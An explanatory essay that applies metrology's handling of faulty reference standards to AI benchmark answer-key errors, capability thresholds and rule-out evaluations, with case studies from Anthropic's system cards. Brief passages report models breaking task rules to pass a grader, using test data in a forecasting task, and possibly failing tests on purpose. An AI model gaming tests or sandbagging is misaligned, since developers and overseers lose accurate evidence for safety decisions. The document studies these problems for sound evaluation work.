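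The check against the prototype was more convincing because comparisons with other little-used weights gave similar results. Six official copies had changed by an average of only 1 microgram relative to the prototype. A weight that the French Academy of Sciences had stored unused in Paris since the previous campaign had also changed by only 1 microgram. These comparisons still couldn't rule out a change in mass common to all eight weights.

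The BIPM's most frequently used working standards had lost the most mass. *Overview of mass calibration work and maintenance of BIPM working standards* (Stock, 2021) attributes the losses to wear and describes a new system with three levels of use. Of the 12 working standards, the BIPM now uses three only once every five years, after cleaning them. It uses another three about once a year and uses the remaining six for most routine work.

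### Correcting the certificates

The BIPM modelled the drift mathematically, so it could correct each old calibration according to its date. PTB's *Information on the correction of measurement values of national prototypes*, a notice from Germany's national metrology institute, gives a correction of about −4 micrograms for calibrations in 2003 and −35 micrograms for those in 2013, with a roughly linear change in between. A calibration from 2008 would need a correction of about −20 micrograms.

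CIPM (2015), a recommendation by the committee that supervises the BIPM, set out how to handle results already issued:

- The BIPM would update its certificates for one-kilogram standards from 2003 to 2013.
- National institutes would use the new values from then on, and take appropriate action on informing their own customers and correcting their certificates.
- Scientists would update their measurements of the Planck constant, which was to define the new kilogram.
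- Published comparisons between national institutes would stay as they were.

Most customers had no reason to worry. National institutes' stated uncertainties for one-kilogram calibrations ranged from 28 to 1,850 micrograms, and a change of 35 micrograms hardly matters when the uncertainty is near the top of that range. PTB offered corrected certificates only for calibrations up to five years old with an expanded uncertainty of no more than 80 micrograms per kilogram. It corrected the latest certificate for free, but customers had to apply and send in the original. PTB advised customers with older calibrations to get a new calibration.

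The new definition of the kilogram doesn't depend on any metal object, but it still needs conventions. In the first comparison of experiments that realise the definition, two of the most precise participants disagreed. Until independent experiments agree well enough, laboratories use a consensus value, which the BIPM describes as the average of the last three comparison results.

### A definition that was too loose and a number kept by convention

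The kelvin used to be defined by setting the triple point of water, the one temperature at which ice, liquid water and vapour can exist together, at 273.16 kelvins. But water with more of the heavy isotopes of hydrogen and oxygen has a slightly different triple point, and the definition did not specify an isotopic composition. In 2005 the CIPM specified one, essentially that of a standard ocean water. The triple point stayed at 273.16 kelvins, and laboratories could calculate a small correction for water with a different composition. Benchmark maintainers leave a similar gap if they publish scores without stating the tools and token limit that the models had.

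Radiocarbon laboratories have kept a number that they know is wrong. Living things contain a little radioactive carbon-14, which decays after they die, so the fraction left gives an age. Willard Libby, who developed the method, used a half-life of 5,568 years. Later measurements gave about 5,730, but by then laboratories had published many ages. They agreed to go on using Libby's figure for what they call conventional radiocarbon ages:

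age = −(5,568 / ln 2) × ln F

where F is the fraction of carbon-14 left. If a quarter remains, the conventional age is 11,136 years, and the better half-life would give 11,460.

This does little harm, because multiplying by 1.029 corrects any such age. Archaeologists also use a calibration curve to convert the uncorrected age to a calendar date, since the amount of carbon-14 in the air has varied. Scientists built the curve largely from tree rings of known age, using the same half-life, so the error cancels.

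If METR found that it had overestimated all its human task times by the same factor, it could likewise keep the labels and publish the factor. A single factor would not correct errors that vary from task to task, or wrong answer keys.

### What laboratories must do when results prove wrong

Two international standards require corrections from laboratories and producers that claim to follow them. Under ISO/IEC 17025, which covers testing and calibration, a laboratory that discovers faulty work must assess how serious it is, including the effect on earlier results. If necessary, it must notify customers and recall the work. An amended report must identify what changed and, where appropriate, give the reason. A completely new report must refer to the one it replaces.

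ISO 17034 requires producers of reference materials to assess whether a material is uniform and stable, and to have a procedure for dealing with faulty material, including any that customers already have.

ISO/IEC 17025 lets each laboratory set its own risk levels for deciding what to do. PTB, for example, set a limit of 80 micrograms. Benchmark maintainers could likewise state in advance how large a change in a score would lead them to contact the people who had relied on the score.

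### Which practices carry over to benchmarks

| Practice | Example from metrology | Version for benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Use several fixed points | Four carbonates in place of one | Many anchor items, and anchor models from different developers |
| Check against a standard that is rarely used | The prototype kilogram | A private set of items that maintainers run once or twice a year |
| State the anchor's uncertainty | LSVEC's change from ± 0.00 to ± 0.15‰ | The error rate among anchor keys, or the spread of human times for each task |
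| Publish a conversion | The line for old carbon values | Old and new scores for each model |
| Notify users | PTB's offer to its customers | Messages to developers and leaderboards that published scores |

The private set is the most useful of these to copy, since benchmark items also wear out with use. A working standard loses only a few micrograms a year, but an item can become useless as soon as its answer gets into a model's training data. Maintainers therefore can't assume that they can use a model of gradual drift, like the BIPM's, to estimate how far an old score was off.

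Conversions carry over less well to benchmarks. Samples with the same reported carbon value need the same correction, whether they are oil or sugar, but two models with the same score may need different corrections if one matched more of the wrong answer keys. Maintainers therefore have to re-grade each model's responses.

Metrologists can also remeasure the original material. Laboratories have analysed the NBS 22 oil for about four decades, and they could measure it again when the carbon scale changed. Once a developer withdraws an AI model, outsiders cannot rerun it and have only its stored responses.

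An issuer can notify only the users it can identify. The BIPM has a record of every certificate it issued, but anyone can download a public benchmark without leaving a name. Maintainers can at least write to developers who have published scores, and build a version check into the test software that warns people who run an outdated copy.

### Proposals for a metrology of AI, and their critics

In *Metrology for AI* (2019), Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo proposed treating a benchmark dataset as a measuring instrument. Researchers would report its precision and the smallest difference it can detect, so that readers could judge whether a gap between two systems is larger than the instrument's error. NIST, the American national metrology institute, makes similar recommendations in its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), which asks organisations to report uncertainty with their test results, compare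 those results with benchmarks and document how they obtained them.

Following this advice would have made several errors in earlier benchmarks easier to see. But an uncertainty estimate is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it, as the BIPM's estimate of 7 micrograms shows. A benchmark's margin of error is likewise unreliable if it doesn't account for wrong answer keys.

A deeper objection is that a benchmark may not measure any well-defined quantity. A lump of metal has a mass whether or not anyone owns a kilogram standard, but it is less clear that "coding ability" exists apart from the tasks people choose to test it with. Raji, Bender and colleagues argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) that no finite dataset can stand for general ability, however carefully it is collected. On this view, correcting every answer key would make a score more accurate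 but would not establish what the score measures.

In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) draw on the social sciences instead. Social scientists often study contested concepts, such as democracy, that they can't observe directly. Before choosing test items, they settle on an explicit definition, which others can then dispute. For a benchmark, this would mean writing down what counts as coding ability before deciding whether a task belongs in the set.

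The contrast with physical measurement is real but easy to exaggerate, because some physical quantities also depend on the method used to measure them. Camin and colleagues describe this problem for isotopes in the hydrogen that is firmly bound in organic materials such as wood. Laboratories first have to remove or control the loosely bound hydrogen, which swaps places with hydrogen in the surrounding water vapour. They use different methods to do this, and their results can differ by 10 to 80‰. Metrologists are treating the values of the affected reference materials as provisional while they work on a common procedure. Benchmark maintainers can do the same for a disputed ability by publishing the definition and test procedure with the score, and by marking the score as provisional until other tests of the same ability agree with it.

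## Resetting a capability threshold

When maintainers correct a benchmark's answer key, most scores rise, and a model can cross a fixed threshold without having become more capable. Developers then have to decide whether to move the threshold too, which depends on why it was set at that score.

### Four kinds of threshold

| Threshold | Example | What to recompute after a correction |
|---|---|---|
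| Cut score on a set of items | More than half of 45 programming tasks | The model's score and, if items were removed, the number of marks needed |
| Human baseline | The average score of virology experts | The model's score and the experts' scores |
| Reference model | The score of a model whose risks the developer has already assessed | Both models' scores |
| Described capability | Doing the whole job of an entry-level researcher | The scores, then the judgement that rests on them |

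Developers mix absolute thresholds with thresholds that depend on how well experts did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, for example, uses both.

When testers correct an answer key, they have to re-grade the human baseline too, which is easy to overlook. An expert who gave the right answer to a wrongly keyed question lost a mark, just as a model would. Testers need each expert's answers to fix this, because an average doesn't show who was right on which question. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave its virology test to experts, who averaged 22.1%. Anthropic treats a model as having reached the threshold if it does at least as well as the experts, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%. Re-grading would change that result only if it raised the experts' average by over 26 points more than it raised the model's score.

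Testers also have to compare people and models on the same items. For a bioinformatics test, Anthropic had a human baseline for only some of the questions. People scored 0.623 on those questions, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.732. Anthropic also reported the model's score of 0.737 on the whole test. A wrong answer in the key for any other question would not affect the comparison with people.

Comparisons with a reference model are less sensitive to wrong keys. If both models match the wrong keys equally often, the errors shrink the gap between their scores but can't reverse it. Anthropic relied on such a comparison when it released Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same safeguards as Claude Opus 4.6, because Sonnet scored no higher on most automated tests. However, any mistake in assessing the reference model carries over to the new one. The test setup can also favour the reference model. Claude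 Opus 4 scored 0.355 on a set of AI research tasks, below the older Claude Sonnet 3.7's 0.440, and Anthropic suspected this was partly because it had tuned the prompts for the older model.

When a threshold is defined by a described capability, a score is only evidence of whether a model has reached it. Anthropic's threshold AI R&D-4 is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic chose a score of 0.6 on the same set of research tasks as a level below which it could confidently say that a model lacks this ability. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.604, but Anthropic still judged that it had not reached AI R&D-4, because the tasks are short compared with a researcher's job.

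### A cut of 60 out of 100

Suppose the threshold is 60 marks out of 100, ten answer keys are wrong, and a model scored 58 with those keys. On the ten affected items, the model gave the right answer to eight, matched the wrong key on one, and gave a different wrong answer on the other. Correcting the keys adds eight marks and removes one, so the model's score rises to 65.

| Where the 60 came from | New cut | Model at 65 |
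|---|---|---|
| An absolute standard of solving 60% of such problems | 60 | Above |
| The average of a group of experts, who get 66 on the corrected keys | 66 | Below |
| The score of a reference system, which gets 67 on the corrected keys | 67 | Below |
| A judgement that any model with the dangerous ability would score at least 60 | None until experts reconsider the judgement | Undecided |

The model trailed the reference system by 2 marks both before and after the correction. A developer who re-graded only the model would wrongly conclude that it was 5 marks ahead.

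Deleting the ten items leaves the model with 57 marks on the 90 sound items, or 63.3%. An absolute standard of 60% now means 54 marks, so the model passes it. If the developer forgot to lower the cut from 60 marks, the standard would rise to 66.7% and the model would appear to be below it. A policy should therefore state such a cut as a percentage.

### Keep, convert or derive afresh

Keeping the number is appropriate if the threshold was meant as an absolute standard. It takes no work and leaves no room to manipulate the result. If the 60 was instead taken from a reference system's score, keeping it makes safeguards apply to models weaker than the reference, which is cautious but may be wasteful.

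Converting a threshold to the corrected answer key makes sense when the threshold came from the score of a human baseline or a reference model. The best way is to re-grade the original answers with the corrected key. If those answers are lost, a developer can make a rough estimate by dividing the old score by the share of items that were keyed correctly. For example, a reference system that scored 60% when 10% of the keys were wrong had a true accuracy of about 60/0.9, or 66.7%. This assumes that the system seldom matched the wrong keys and was as good on those items as on the others.

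A threshold converted using one model's change in score may not hold for another model. When Xiao and Cai corrected the answer keys of a tax benchmark with 300 cases, three models gained 15, 20 and 25 marks. If the threshold had been the first model's original score of 209 marks, adding that model's gain would raise it to 224, while adding the third model's gain would raise it to 234.

Deriving a new number is slower, but it is the only option if the old one rested on a judgement that no longer holds or if nobody recorded where it came from. Anthropic did this for a trial in which biologists used a model to write a protocol for reconstructing a virus. The trial's designers had listed 18 possible critical failures. Anthropic had said an average of fewer than 4.5 failures, or a score more than twice that of people without the model, would be an important warning sign. It had also said it might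 revise these limits, since even one critical failure would probably ruin a protocol. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the failure limit from 4.5 to 1.8 after further analysis and advice from experts.

The new limit is easier for a model to stay clear of, so a developer might also want the change for commercial reasons. It made no difference to the result for Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 critical failures, and readers can check this because Anthropic published both limits. The other condition, which compares users' scores with the control group's, is harder to check because Anthropic's account of the revised threshold mentions only critical failures. Users of Opus 4.5 had scored 1.97 times as high as the control group, just short of double.

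If a model scores 65 against a threshold of 60, its developer has an incentive to claim afterwards that the 60 was a reference score and can be revised. Writing down the reason for a threshold before testing helps guard against this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Developers who follow it state which scores would indicate that a dangerous ability is present or absent, why, and whether they chose these ranges before running the test. In one of the paper's example answers, a score below 60% counts as strong evidence against expert-level ability because science undergraduates score 60%. Anyone who later found errors in that test's answer key would therefore know to re-grade the undergraduates' answers.

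If the records don't settle the question, it is safer to use the lowest plausible cutoff until somebody derives a new one. In the example above, that cutoff is 60, so the model that scored 65 would get the safeguards.

### Recalibrated blood tests

Doctors have faced the same choice with three common blood tests.

HbA1c is the share of a person's haemoglobin that has sugar attached to it, and doctors use it to diagnose diabetes. A more specific reference method gives lower results than the older American scale. The usual diagnostic cut of 6.5% on the older scale corresponds to 48 millimoles per mole, which would be 4.8% if written as a percentage. Laboratories convert between the two with

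older scale (%) = 0.0915 × new result (mmol/mol) + 2.15

The cutoff has a new value but identifies the same patients. The different unit also makes it hard to mistake a new result for an old one.

Doctors kept the threshold for kidney disease but changed how they estimated kidney function from creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. One widely used formula was 186 × creatinine^(−1.154), multiplied by factors for age and other characteristics. Standardised calibration lowered creatinine readings by about 5% compared with those used to develop the formula. Lower creatinine indicates better kidney function, so the old formula would have overstated kidney function by about 6%. Researchers corrected this by changing 186 to 175, so doctors could still treat a lasting result below 60 as a sign of kidney disease. Without that change, a patient with a correct result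 of 58 would have received a result of about 62, above the threshold.

Doctors measure a protein called prostate-specific antigen (PSA) when they look for prostate cancer. Tests calibrated to a World Health Organization standard give results roughly 20 to 25% lower than tests with an older commercial calibration. A traditional cutoff of 4.0 nanograms per millilitre on the older calibration corresponds to about 3.1 on the newer one. If a laboratory changes its calibration but keeps the 4.0 cutoff, a man whose result would have been 4.5 gets about 3.5 and may not be offered further tests. Keeping the old cutoff is risky here because the recalibration lowers results, whereas correcting a benchmark's answer key usually raises scores.

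### NAEP's achievement levels

American testers had to correct a set of cut scores in the 1990s. NAEP, the national survey whose reading scores had an unexplained fall in 1986, reports how many pupils reach each of several achievement levels. According to NCES, the federal statistics centre that runs the survey, the reading levels date from 1992 and were set by a modified Angoff process, in which panel members judge how a pupil who only just reaches a level would do on each item. Statisticians then convert these judgements into a cut score.

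Education Week (1995) reported in October that the conversion gave too much weight to questions with written answers. Correcting this error lowered the score needed for each level.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, the panel's judgements imply a cut of 230 on the multiple-choice questions and 250 on the written ones. If the written questions get 60% of the weight, the cut is 0.4 × 230 + 0.6 × 250 = 242. If they should have had 30%, the correct cut is 236. Correcting the weight moves a pupil with 238 up a level, although neither the pupil's answers nor the panel's judgements have changed.

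At the time of the report, the board responsible for the levels had not said whether it would reset them. NCES records that the reading levels were corrected in 1996 for an "information weighting error". The National Academies later wrote that the original 1992 cut scores for reading and mathematics were still in use after almost 25 years, except in 12th-grade mathematics. The two accounts are consistent if "original" refers to the standards the panels set in 1992 and the correction changed only how statisticians placed those standards on the scale.

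If benchmark developers kept each expert's judgement of each item, they could recalculate a threshold after removing a faulty item or changing its weight, without asking the experts again. Recalculating would not correct bad judgements. Critics of the achievement levels for NAEP, a US school assessment, have argued that the panels' task was confusing and their answers inconsistent.

NAEP had also found an error in the pupils' scores a few weeks earlier. Education Week (1995) reported in September that when officials recalculated the average scores for a grade, they typically moved by one point, and by four at most, on a 500-point scale. An official said nobody needed to reinterpret the data. That may be true of averages, but an error of a few points in either the pupils' scores or the cut scores can change how many pupils reach a level.

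### The hard subset of SWE-bench Verified

Anthropic used part of SWE-bench Verified as a rule-out evaluation, a test on which a low enough score counts as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets safeguards for increasingly capable models, included a checkpoint for models that can independently do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. Anthropic aimed to meet, or nearly meet, the stricter ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) security standard by the time a model reached this checkpoint.

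The subset consists of tasks that, by the benchmark's estimates, would take a software engineer more than an hour. A model reached the threshold if it passed more than 50% of them on average over ten runs. No model in the table reached the threshold.

| Model | Average passed | Share | Faulty tasks that could hide a pass, if repaired | Faulty tasks that could hide a pass, if deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
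| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.4 of 42 | 36.7% | 6 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 16.6 of 42 | 39.5% | 5 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.4 of 42 | 43.8% | 3 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.4 of 45 | 45.3% | 3 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21 of 45 | 46.7% | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.24 of 45 | 47.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.7 of 45 | 48.2% | 1 | 2 |

The last two columns are hypothetical. They give the smallest number of faulty tasks that could have kept the model under the threshold, assuming the model never passed them and would always pass them once repaired. For Sonnet 4.6, one faulty task would be enough, because repairing it would raise the score to 22.7 of 45, or 50.4%. If the maintainers deleted faulty tasks instead of repairing them, it would take two.

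Anthropic describes the tasks it selected as "valid" but has not defined the term or reported how many of them are faulty. OpenAI's audit found that at least 16.4% of tasks in the whole benchmark are faulty, but that figure can't be applied to the subset, since long tasks may be faulty more or less often than short ones. It is therefore unknown whether wrong grading kept any of these models below 50%.

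Anthropic also changed the size of the subset, adding three tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and raising the threshold from 21 to 22.5, although its description of the threshold still mentions 42 problems. Sonnet 4.5's average on the original 42 could be anywhere from 17.4 (41.4%), if it always passed the three new tasks, to 20.4 (48.6%), if it never did. Opus 4.1 scored 43.8% on those 42, so we can't tell from the published totals which model did better on them. In either case, Sonnet 4.5 would have stayed below 50% on both sets.

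### How the subset lost its role

In May 2025 the subset was one of two tests for the checkpoint. The other was a task in which a model writes a program to remove near-duplicate lines from a file. Anthropic had set the threshold at a 20% success rate. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts (33%) and Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29 (28%). Anthropic concluded that the task was no longer valid as a rule-out evaluation.

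By September 2025 only the SWE-bench subset remained. Sonnet 4.5 scored below 50% on it, but Anthropic wrote that its models were "arguably" at the checkpoint and that it had met the ASL-3 security standard. After that, a low score on the subset could not justify leaving out the safeguards tied to the checkpoint. Anthropic kept reporting the scores through at least Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026.

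Anthropic used different tests for the next threshold, AI R&D-4, but soon these could no longer show that a model fell below it either. Opus 4.5 roughly reached the levels Anthropic had set for the tests, so the company also relied on a survey of its employees. For Opus 4.6, it did not use the automated tests in its decision and relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In the final count, none of them believed that three months of improvements to the surrounding software could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher.

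Five of the 16 had at first said that such a replacement was likely or already possible. Some of their other answers were inconsistent with this, so Anthropic contacted all five, and each either had a different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic doesn't report asking the other eleven to reconsider. Checking only the answers on one side can bias a survey for the same reason that checking only a model's failures can bias a corrected score. Here the bias would make the model look less capable.

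Anthropic called the case for ruling out AI R&D-4 "more tenuous than for any previous model". The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release the model under ASL-3 but thought the process behind it was breaking down. A survey has no answer key to correct, but it is harder for an outsider to repeat than a benchmark.

### Errors that make a model look safe

A wrong answer key or a faulty grader can make a model's score too low or too high. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a rigid grader that accepts only one unit of measurement and so hides a model's ability. A grader that is too lenient gives marks for guesses. On an ordinary leaderboard, both faults distort the ranking. In a rule-out evaluation, the rigid grader can lead a developer to omit safeguards that a model needs, while the lenient one can lead to unnecessary safeguards or further tests.

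Anthropic has found lenient errors. In two versions of a task about speeding up code, recent models broke the rules and the grader accepted the result, so Anthropic dropped both versions. In a forecasting task, Sonnet 4.6 beat the threshold in two attempts, but reviewers who read the records found that it had used the test data to prepare its answer.

High scores like these attract attention because they suggest that a model is dangerous. But reviewers who check only surprising successes will remove false alarms and miss correct answers marked as failures, which make a model look safer than it is. Checking failures matters more in a rule-out evaluation. Checking only failures biases scores upwards, which is a fault on a leaderboard but errs on the side of caution here. If there is time, reviewers should also sample the passes, since a threshold that triggers too easily causes problems too.

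Repeated attempts protect against some of these errors. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic found failures in grading and in the format of submitted answers across its AI research tests. It didn't think they affected the overall picture, because it ran each test 30 times and in most cases reported the best result. Reporting the best result is a good defence against random faults. If a grader wrongly rejects half of all correct answers at random, the chance that it rejects 30 in a row is about one in a billion. But 30 attempts are no better than one if the grader rejects the same correct answer every time. Both kinds of fault lower an average, such as the one Anthropic used for the SWE-bench subset.

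### Safeguards during a review

It can take weeks to establish the right answers to disputed items, and a developer has to decide what to do with the model in the meantime. One can calculate the range of scores that the model could end up with:

- the lowest possible score is the current score minus the disputed items that the model passed
- the highest possible score is the current score plus the disputed items that it failed.

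In the earlier example, the model scored 58 and passed one of the ten disputed items, so its final score must lie between 57 and 67. If the threshold is a fixed score of 60, the developer can't rule out the capability until the review is over. If the model had scored 48, its final score could be at most 58, so the review wouldn't affect the decision. If the threshold is set relative to a reference model, the developer has to calculate the possible range of the difference between the two models' scores, because each disputed item can change both.

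Whether to apply safeguards to a model in the uncertain range depends on the costs. Let *p* be the probability that the model is really above the threshold, M the harm to expect if it is and has no safeguards, and F the cost of safeguards that prove unnecessary. Provisional safeguards are worthwhile if

p × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as p > F / (F + M). If a miss is 19 times as costly as a false alarm, safeguards are worthwhile from a probability of 5%. Nobody can measure M with any precision for a catastrophic risk, so the formula mainly shows why even a small probability can be enough.

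The argument is strongest when a decision can't be undone. A developer can add safeguards later to a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded. McCaslin and colleagues make a similar point about the need for clear test reports before such releases. A developer that plans to release a model for download should therefore finish reviewing the disputed items first.

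Anthropic has applied safeguards under uncertainty several times, though for reasons other than wrong answer keys. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a "precautionary, provisional action". It had not established that the model was above the threshold, but it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It kept Sonnet 4 at the lower standard. By February 2026 it had also put in place the measures required for AI R&D-4, although it didn't believe its models had reached that threshold. Once a developer has safeguards in place, one wrong answer key matters much less when a model scores near the threshold.

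False alarms still do harm. Safeguards can block legitimate work, and Anthropic acknowledged that blocking suspicious cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.6 might hinder researchers and defenders. It is often unclear how much legitimate work is blocked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused only 0.02% of harmless requests in one of Anthropic's tests, but that test left out the safeguards' separate filters, so the rate in normal use may be higher. Extra security and testing also take staff time, and people may start to ignore alarms if too many are false.

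A developer can limit these drawbacks by announcing when the review will end and what result would lift the safeguards. It can also plan for uncertainty by using two thresholds. In one virology test, Anthropic treats a score below 50% as ruling out a dangerous ability and a score above 80% as showing that it is present, and it requires further tests for scores in between. With a gap that wide, a few errors in the answer key could move a model into or out of the middle range, but they would be very unlikely to move it from "ruled out" to "present".

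### When developers have to look again

A rule that requires new tests when a model improves may not require them when an old test proves faulty. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that applied to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model needed a comprehensive assessment if it was "notably more capable" than before, meaning either a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of the resources behind a model's performance) or six months of accumulated improvements in training and ways of drawing out its abilities. Below that standard, "no further testing is necessary". Neither condition covers errors in earlier tests. The six-month limit would eventually have led to a new assessment, but a developer could have relied on a wrong result until then.

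The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer. It asks signatories to update their report on a model if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their justification for accepting its risks has been materially undermined. Finding errors in a benchmark's answer key would meet this condition if the justification depended on a low score and the corrected score could cross the threshold. It probably wouldn't if the model was far below the threshold or several other tests supported the same conclusion.

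STREAM covers what developers should disclose and leaves the duty to re-test to others. For full credit, a report has to state how its authors made the answer key, whether anyone checked it independently and what they did with ambiguous questions. It also has to describe the human baseline, including who took part and how their test differed from the model's. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a report can meet the standard even if the test is badly flawed, as long as readers have enough information to notice the flaws.

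Developers could also use one of STREAM's criteria to set a trigger for re-assessment. Under this criterion, they are expected to state what evidence would falsify their conclusions about a model, and whether they recorded these conditions before the test. For a rule-out evaluation, they could include the number of wrong answer keys that would prompt a re-assessment. Anthropic could have written for Sonnet 4.6 that it would reconsider the result on the SWE-bench subset if reviewers found even one task whose tests rejected correct work. For Sonnet 4, the number would have been six.

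## What corrected labels cannot repair

If a model fails a hacking test after the developer has corrected every answer key, the developer still can't conclude that the model is unable to break into real systems. Correct keys let graders mark the responses properly, but the model may have had poor tools, or the test may leave out methods that real attackers use.

### From a correct score to a real ability

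A model that correctly answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on other questions from the same set. But attackers don't pick their tasks from a question set, and Barnett and Thiergart (2024) warn in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a model may do much better in practice than in the test.

Low scores are especially hard to interpret because the test setup may have held the model back. On CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. With a better scaffold from another project, Naptime, the same model exploited 71% of them with one attempt each and all of them with several. Checking the answer keys could not have revealed that the setup caused the low first score.

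Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a test can show the least a model can do but can't set an upper limit, which is a serious objection to rule-out evaluations. They add that a model might recognise a test and fail on purpose. Correcting the answer key doesn't help in that case, because the model's answers really are wrong.

They still see uses for imperfect scores. A success proves that the model has the ability, and a published result gives developers and governments a shared fact to base decisions on. When the concern is misuse by people, they accept that a model's failure on a test could in principle be reassuring, if the testers are better than any likely attacker at getting results out of the model. They don't think current testers meet that condition.

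Even a weak test provides some evidence, and one can calculate how much. Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability, and *q* the chance that the test would reveal it. If a model without the ability always fails, then after a failure

P(ability) = p(1 − q) / (p(1 − q) + 1 − p)

Suppose there is a 20% chance (*p*) that a model has an ability before it is tested. If it does, the testers' tools bring out the ability 30% of the time, but a faulty grader rejects a third of those successes, so the model passes only 20% of the time (*q*). After a failure, the probability that the model has the ability is 16.7%. Repairing the grader lowers this to 14.9%. If the testers also improve their tools to bring out the ability 90% of the time, it falls to 2.4%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a developer with correct keys may still need to spend most of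 its effort on tools, repeated attempts and extra training for the task. The developer should also describe a low score as a failure under the stated conditions.

That remedy is weaker for models that act on their own. Testers who try hard can match what an ordinary criminal would get out of a model, but a model with harmful aims might use abilities that no tester had found.

### Questions that models have already seen

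Omni-MATH, which contains 4,428 Olympiad-level mathematics problems, includes a question about the smallest positive integer that doesn't appear in any problem from a particular contest. Nobody could work this out without the contest papers, but GPT-5 answered it correctly. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, take this as a sign that models may have seen the problems in training. Even though the answer key is right, GPT-5's correct answer is not evidence of mathematical ability.

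Exposure to benchmark items doesn't always raise a model's score. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites Magar and Schwartz's distinction between memorising an item and exploiting it, since a model can store a question without the memory changing its answer. The paper also describes a test for exposure. The order of questions in a dataset is usually arbitrary, so a model that assigns a higher probability to the published order than to shuffled ones has been trained on the dataset. The test doesn't measure how much this training raised the model's score.

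Researchers can estimate the gain by rewording the questions. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) treats an exposed question as a faulty anchor item, because models that have seen it answer it correctly more often than equally able models that haven't. The paper compares results on each question with results on a paraphrase that tests the same skill. A model that has only memorised the published wording should do worse on the paraphrase. Comparing older and newer models would not isolate the effect of exposure, since newer models are usually both more capable and more exposed.

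If contamination rarely changes rankings, it may do little harm to a leaderboard. But it does change scores, and a capability threshold depends on the size of a score.

Rewording questions has limits too, because it doesn't expose all memorisation. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found that models' accuracy on MMLU fell when the wording changed, but it distinguishes word-for-word memory from a more diffuse kind that survives paraphrasing. Only new questions can expose the second kind. Searching the web for copies can also miss memorisation. In science and technology subjects, tests of the models' behaviour put memorisation about 38 percentage points higher than a search of public pages did. The best remedy is therefore to write new items and keep them private, at least until the models under test have finished training.

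### Wrong answers that models have learned

A model may also have learned a benchmark's mistakes. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this while correcting a test in which a model picks the dictionary sense of one word in a sentence. In one test sentence, American companies buy stakes in auctioned "fields". The test's original label was the sense meaning cleared farmland, but the fields contain oil.

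The test had 4,917 items, too many for experts to review in full. Philippov and colleagues ran eight variants of GPT-5.5 and flagged an item if at least six disputed its label, which produced 363 items. Three professional lexicographers then reviewed each one independently, without seeing the old label. The rule for combining their choices was fixed in advance:

- If at least two chose the same sense, it became the label, whether or not it matched the old one.
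- If at least two said that the item had no answer, or all three chose different senses, the item was removed.

The lexicographers kept 307 items, 124 of them unanimously, and changed the label on 211. The other 56 were dropped, 27 because at least two reviewers couldn't answer and 29 because no two agreed.

The changed items provide a test for memorised labels. A model that had learned the published answers should keep giving the old ones and lose marks when the key changes. Here is how three systems did on the 211 items:

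| System | Gave the old label | Gave the new label | Gave neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 190 | 16 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 | 177 | 17 |
| ConSeC | 79 | 113 | 19 |

ConSeC is an older, specialised system trained on a similar collection of labelled text. The two general models mostly gave answers that nobody had yet published as labels, so the models can't have copied those answers. Philippov and colleagues call this evidence, but not proof, that the models weren't repeating the old key.

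The evidence on GPT-5.5 is weaker than it looks because the lexicographers reviewed an item only if GPT-5.5 had mostly rejected its label. Any wrong label that the model had memorised and kept repeating would have gone unreviewed and so could not appear in the table. Claude Fable 5 provides better evidence because Anthropic released it after the flagging was finished. But it may have been trained on much the same public text as GPT-5.5, and any wrong label that both had memorised would also have gone unreviewed.

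The test also can't detect memorised labels that are correct. The revised benchmark kept the old label on 4,650 of its 4,861 items. Where that label is correct, a model that memorised it gives the same answer as a model that understands the sentence.

A stronger test would start with wrong labels that people found in a random sample, without help from a model. Researchers could then check whether models give the benchmark's wrong answer more often when a question has its original wording than when it is paraphrased. A higher rate with the original wording would suggest memorization, while similar rates would suggest an ordinary mistake.

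Developers can undo some of the damage by retraining a model on corrected labels. Philippov and colleagues used AI models to relabel SemCor, the 226,036 examples on which three older systems, including ConSeC, had been trained. The relabelling cost between $155 and $866, depending on which AI model they used. After retraining, all three systems gained several points on tests that had not been relabelled. Developers can afford to retrain a small system, but they are less likely to retrain a large general model because of one benchmark, and outsiders can't retrain it.

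### When the judge misreads the answer

When a question has a free-form answer, a grader must decide whether a response means the same as the key. Many benchmarks use an AI judge for this, and the judge can be wrong even when the key is right.

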